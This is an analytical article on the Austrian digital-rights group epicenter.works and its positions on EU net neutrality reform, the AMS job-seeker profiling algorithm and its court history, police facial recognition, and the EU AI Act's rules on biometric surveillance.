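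Lohninger debated Telekom's representative, Jakob Greiner, at re:publica 2025. The conference programme contrasted a "two-class internet" with the efficient operation of a network by proven methods. According to the blog post *How Deutsche Telekom Starves Its Own Customers*, Telekom argues more broadly that large technology companies generate enormous traffic without contributing to the cost of the network. Telekom also cites a Cologne court's ruling that Meta had to pay it for carrying data. The cost argument is weaker against a public broadcaster or a small company than against Meta, and epicenter.works says large American technology companies get discounts. The ruling supports Telekom's right to charge for a service, but it doesn't settle whether Telekom may create the congestion that makes the service necessary.

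The complainants also face a legal difficulty, because BEREC listed interconnection between networks as outside the regulation's scope when it presented its guidelines in 2016. The guidelines do let regulators consider interconnection practices that limit users' rights, for instance where a provider uses them to get round the law. The complaint therefore depends on proving that the bottlenecks are deliberate, or at least that they prevent customers from using the services they choose.

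### Reforming EU telecoms law

The European Commission now wants to fold the 2015 regulation into a broader Digital Networks Act. A civil society coalition warned that this would make the rules less certain, according to Digital Watch's *Civil society groups warn EU Digital Networks Act could weaken net neutrality*. Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act* reported that the mobile operators' association GSMA wants the EU to go further and withdraw privacy and net neutrality rules that it says overlap with others.

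epicenter.works and its allies have revived savetheinternet.eu in response. SaveTheInternet.eu's *round two* accepts that 5G networks can offer connections of different quality, but demands that customers, and not their provider, decide which app gets which. It also opposes amendments in Parliament that it says would let telecoms companies track what people do online. The campaign expects the process to last about three more years and has yet to announce its main call to action.

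epicenter.works has found some unlikely allies in the fight over payments for traffic. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, published on a technology industry blog, Stecher (2026) accused Parliament's lead negotiator, Michał Kobosko, of writing network fees into the law. Large online platforms have their own reasons to oppose such fees, since they would have to pay them. On 1 December the German digital policy association D64 published an open letter, *Hören Sie auf, an der Netzneutralität zu rütteln, Herr Wildberger!* (Lensing, 2026), asking the minister Karsten Wildberger to defend the existing rules in Brussels.

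Lohninger also opposes a single EU telecoms regulator. The argument for one is that companies working across borders would face one interpretation of the law instead of 27, and his own study supports it. National regulators disagreed even about when a provider may block network ports, the numbered channels that different services use. Maximum fines ranged from four-digit to eight-digit sums in euros, and some countries had set no penalties two years after the law took effect. But a central regulator would not necessarily be stricter. BEREC's common guidelines allowed most zero-rating to continue until the court intervened, and if a single authority made the same mistake, no national regulator could depart from it.

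## Positions on artificial intelligence

### The AMS algorithm

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a system that would sort job seekers by their predicted chance of finding work. Its official name was the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but most Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. It consisted of logistic regressions, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and was hardly artificial intelligence by today's standards. epicenter.works campaigned against the system for years.

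*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a study by researchers in Vienna and Michigan, reconstructs the system from official documents. The system estimated each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and at least 180 days within two years. People who scored above 66% on the first measure went into group A, those below 25% on the second went into group C, and the rest went into group B, which was to get most of the support. The AMS argued that expensive programmes made little difference to groups A and C. It expected people in A to find work anyway, and planned to send those in C to an outside advice service. According to Kontrast.at, a news site openly critical of the system, group C would have held about 120,000 of 340,000 unemployed people on 2017 figures.

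The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, lists ten inputs to the system, including age, sex, citizenship, education, health problems, care duties and previous career. The system did not account for motivation, debts, addiction or housing. Each characteristic added or subtracted points, and a formula converted the total into a probability. According to figures from Kontrast.at, being over 50 subtracted 0.7 points and a health impairment 0.67. Being a woman subtracted 0.14, and care duties subtracted another 0.15, but only for women. A completed apprenticeship added 0.27.

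In a logistic regression, losing 0.7 points roughly halves the odds. If a younger job seeker had a 40% chance, someone over 50 with the same record would have just under 25% and drop into group C. The deduction for women was much smaller. Where a man had a 67% chance, a woman with the same record would have about 64%, which would move her from group A to B and entitle her to more support. These examples only give a sense of scale, because the AMS used 96 models, depending on the prediction, the completeness of a person's employment record and the length of their unemployment. The AMS released only two, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*.

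The AMS replied that the scores described the labour market as it was. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said of the system that "logically it cannot discriminate itself", as quoted by the Austrian Academy of Sciences. He had a point about the forecast, because if employers turn down older applicants, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. But the AMS could have used the same forecast to spend more, rather than less, on the people with the worst prospects. A person's chance of finding work also doesn't show how much a training course would improve it. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* also warns of a feedback loop, in which people who get less help stay unemployed for longer, which lowers the scores of similar people later on.

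Kopf also promised to spend half of the AMS's resources on women, and said women were underrepresented in group C. According to the study, however, a policy of equal funding for men and women had recently ended.

The system's accuracy is disputed too. *Digitalisiertes Patriarchat* (Gress, 2020) reported that the AMS put it at 85%, the best of any such system in the EU. But *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Muehlboeck and colleagues) found that the model would misclassify more than 30% of job seekers in a test. The model also tended to mistakenly put women in the high-chance group, which would get less support. This complicates the usual complaint that the model deducted points for being female, since removing the deduction would probably have put even more women in that group.

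### The petition and the right to overrule the score

epicenter.works sent the AMS eight technical questions in August 2019 and began its public campaign in 2020, with support from the Upper Austrian Chamber of Labour. Its petition had seven demands. People and not computers should decide, and the AMS should build on job seekers' skills instead of penalising their weaknesses. The petition also asked for more money for the AMS, better information about job seekers' rights, full transparency, a risk check before any such system starts, and voluntary participation. The last demand sits awkwardly with the first, because the petition wanted the AMS to shut the system down altogether but also set out terms on which it could run.

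These arguments are those of the association epicenter.works, though Lohninger represented it in the debate. Its *Stoppt den AMS-Algorithmus* (2022), an invitation to a panel discussion in Vienna that April, lists him as a speaker alongside a NEOS member of parliament, an official from the data protection authority and an activist for the unemployed. It calls the AMS algorithm opaque, discriminatory and inhuman, but it is a press release and does not quote him.

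Much of the argument was about the advisers, who the AMS said made the final decision and could move a job seeker to another group. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *When algorithms divide people*, they had this option mainly because the model could not capture motivation, personal appearance and other "soft skills". It was also partly a concession to the trade unions, which told Gress that they had secured it by abstaining when the AMS's governing board approved the system.

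The petition responded that advisers usually had only 15 minutes per session and would be under pressure to justify any disagreement with the computer. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, similarly argued that people tend to trust a computer's verdict and act on it. The AMS's own case for the system makes this worry more plausible, because the AMS promised to free up time for personal advice, and advisers would save little time if they rechecked every score.

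### Five years in court

In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the system from January 2021, when it was due to become compulsory for advisers, unless it had a proper legal basis by then. The authority objected that a public body needs a sufficiently precise law to profile people, and that the law on the employment service described the AMS's tasks only in general terms. It also saw a breach of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but the authority did not consider the guidelines binding and thought that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

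The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It found that the AMS was already allowed to use these data to assess job seekers, and that using a computer to do so made no legal difference. It also found that the decisions were not automated, because advisers had the final say.

The higher court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set this judgment aside on 21 December 2023, relying on an EU ruling from the same month about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU court had held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank bases its own decision largely on that score. By the same test, the AMS score would be an automated decision if it largely determined the group, even if an adviser made the final choice. The lower court had not established how much weight the score would carry, so it had to hold a hearing and decide again.

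On 1 September 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (BVwG) again ruled for the Public Employment Service (AMS), according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The judges found that advisers interviewed each job seeker before making an assessment, were trained to judge people's prospects independently and could correct the score. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes their finding that the assessment took place "with the active involvement of AMS advisors". The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

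The judgment came too late for the AMS, which had already had to delete everything it had developed for the system because the 2020 ban also covered storing the data. Kopf said this destroyed almost all the value of an innovation worth around EUR 2.5 million. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, he said the AMS would not revive the system and that "today one would probably use AI" instead of regressions. He also complained of public prejudgments "against better knowledge".

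epicenter.works therefore got the result it wanted on legal grounds that the court eventually rejected. Some of its criticism remains untested, because the system never went into nationwide use and nobody could measure how often advisers would overrule it under everyday pressure. Nor did the case settle the question of discrimination. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, had called the system very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law, but the proceedings concerned data protection.

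### Police facial recognition

The Austrian police use facial recognition to compare pictures of unknown people with an interior ministry database, which held records on more than 600,000 people in March 2020. epicenter.works told the news agency APA that this was over 8% of the population, although 600,000 is closer to 7%. The association argues that the police have expanded the technology under an outdated provision that doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

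One epicenter.works case began with a protest against a gas conference in Vienna in March 2023, where the police arrested about 140 people. A demonstrator known as N. refused to identify himself, so officers photographed him and later opened proceedings against him. He learned that they had used facial recognition to identify him only when he asked what they had done with his data. According to VOL.AT's *Data Protection Advocates Criticize Use of Facial Recognition at Climate Demonstration*, prosecutions of all 165 activists failed, and epicenter.works filed a complaint for N. with the data protection authority, arguing that the identification had no legal basis. It also said that the police had wrongly identified other people and opened proceedings against some who had not been at the protest. VOL.AT reported no decision on the complaint.

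Lohninger's colleague Sebastian Kneidinger spoke for the association on this case. He pointed to Hungary as a country where the authorities can use facial recognition to restrict protests. N. would accept the software if it seemed absolutely necessary and had clear rules, but never its use against political demonstrations.

Interior minister Gerhard Karner defended the system in an answer to parliament about another case. In 2023 a man spent two months in custody in Serbia after Graz prosecutors issued an international warrant for him as the supposed head of a gang using counterfeit money. The accusation rested on footage from a supermarket camera, which facial recognition software had wrongly matched to him. Karner said the software only compares images, a human always makes the identification, and any further steps need an order from a prosecutor or a judge's approval. He also said the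 police make no real-time comparisons.

His conclusion that this ruled out discrimination by skin colour or gender does not follow, because software that is less accurate for some groups will suggest more wrong candidates from those groups, and a person choosing between similar faces can easily accept its suggestion. In the Serbian case, the safeguards he listed did not prevent a wrongful arrest. His assurance about real-time comparisons is more useful because it distinguishes the existing system from the live surveillance that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, restricts most heavily.

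### The paper of December 2024

epicenter.works set out its position on live surveillance on 10 December 2024, in epicenter.works' *Privatsphäre verteidigen* (2024). The paper names no individual author, so it is evidence of the association's view and not specifically of Lohninger's. It deals with real-time remote biometric identification, which means using AI to recognise people at a distance, by face or gait for example, and matching them against a database with little or no delay.

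The AI Act, in force since August 2024, generally prohibits the police from using such systems in public places. It allows narrow exceptions, for instance to stop an imminent terrorist attack or find someone wanted for a serious crime, but only with approval from a judge or an independent authority. A member state that wants to use an exception must first pass its own law. Austria had no such law, and the association concluded that it should not pass one.

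The association objects to live identification on legal grounds because it scans everyone who passes a camera, including people who have given no cause for suspicion. It compares this with the road-camera powers that the Constitutional Court struck down in 2019, and considers cameras in a crowded city centre more sensitive than those on a motorway. People who feel watched may also stay away from demonstrations.

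The second reason is that the Austrian government, in a statement to the Council of the EU, had called the exceptions too far-reaching and incompatible with the Austrian understanding of proportionate interference with fundamental rights. The association could therefore present its demand as consistent with the government's own position. Finally, the paper argues that the technology makes too many mistakes, and cites the case of an Austrian whom facial recognition had wrongly linked to a crime.

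The police have a serious argument for narrow exceptions. If they have a photograph of someone planning an attack and know which railway station he is likely to use, software could pick him out of a crowd within seconds, and a judge could limit the search to one person, one place and a few hours. The paper recommends a "proven" approach that respects fundamental rights, but does not explain how this would help the police in such an emergency.

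The comparison with the 2019 ruling is also less conclusive than the paper suggests. A judge-approved search for one suspect is narrower than general police access to road-camera data, and the same ruling did not rule out spyware under strict supervision. The court might also accept a tightly limited law on live identification, particularly if the system immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not match.

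The wrongful identification that the paper cites came from a comparison made after the event, which the Austrian police already carry out. Keeping live identification illegal would not have helped that man, or N. But live searches also produce errors. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, a station with 100,000 visitors a day would have about ten false alarms daily, even if the suspect never came. Officers could resolve most of them with an identity check, which may be tolerable for an afternoon but much less so as a routine.

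In a companion article, epicenter.works makes a better case for refusing even narrow exceptions, arguing that these systems create "an infrastructure of constant control". Cameras and software have to be in place before an emergency, and once the state has paid for them, a later government can extend their use by adding offences to a list. Austria's old data retention law is a warning, because prosecutors could use it for much more than the serious crime the EU had in mind. Refusing the first law is a reasonable precaution, although it would leave Austria unable to run a live search in the rare emergency where one would have worked.

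### Verdicts on the AI Act

EDRi had judged the Act more harshly several months earlier. In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (1 May 2024), it called the bans "disappointingly full of holes". EDRi had wanted a full ban on biometric mass surveillance in public places, and argued that the Act instead moved towards legalising live facial recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. It also objected that police and border authorities could still use systems that supposedly read people's emotions, and that the law permits some sorting of people by gender and other sensitive traits. Lohninger was still on EDRi's board, but the statement does not quote him.

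epicenter.works describes the provision as a general ban with exceptions, while EDRi stresses that the exceptions offer governments a blueprint. Both descriptions are fair. The Act does not itself authorise the police to scan a crowd, but a government that wants to do so can now present its bill as following EU rules. EDRi urged campaigners to keep the loopholes out of national law, and epicenter.works made the same demand of the Austrian government in a paper seven months later. EDRi also welcomed the Act's principle that some uses of AI are incompatible with a democratic society, which industry and conservative politicians had resisted.

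In *Wie KI Geflüchtete entrechtet*, a 2025 article about AI and refugees in the magazine Tagebuch, epicenter.works called the Act a good approach in principle, but said that its many exemptions for migration and national security undermined it where the risks were greatest. The association described the result as a parallel set of rules for migrants. It also worried that authorities could use the transition periods until 2030 to try out technology on migrants and later extend it to anyone in Europe.

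The objection is stronger on migration than on national security. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU could not easily have regulated it in full. The rules on migration were more of a political choice, and they affect people who often struggle to challenge mistakes. Authorities had already tested supposed lie detectors on migrants at EU borders in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. According to Tagebuch, Austria's interior ministry was working on AI tools to summarise information about asylum seekers' countries of origin and help assess the credibility of their statements. A mistaken credibility assessment could contribute to the rejection of a genuine refugee.

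Kneidinger, too, criticised the national security exemption when discussing the climate protest, but he used the case to argue for binding rules like the AI Act. epicenter.works thus wants a stricter version of the law, unlike the companies that attack it as too bureaucratic and say it slows innovation.

In its outlook for 2026, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, wrote that the country was behind on implementing the Act and had not yet decided which bodies would supervise the market. The authority was already one of the bodies responsible for protecting fundamental rights under the Act, and it expected to take on its extra duties with a tight budget.
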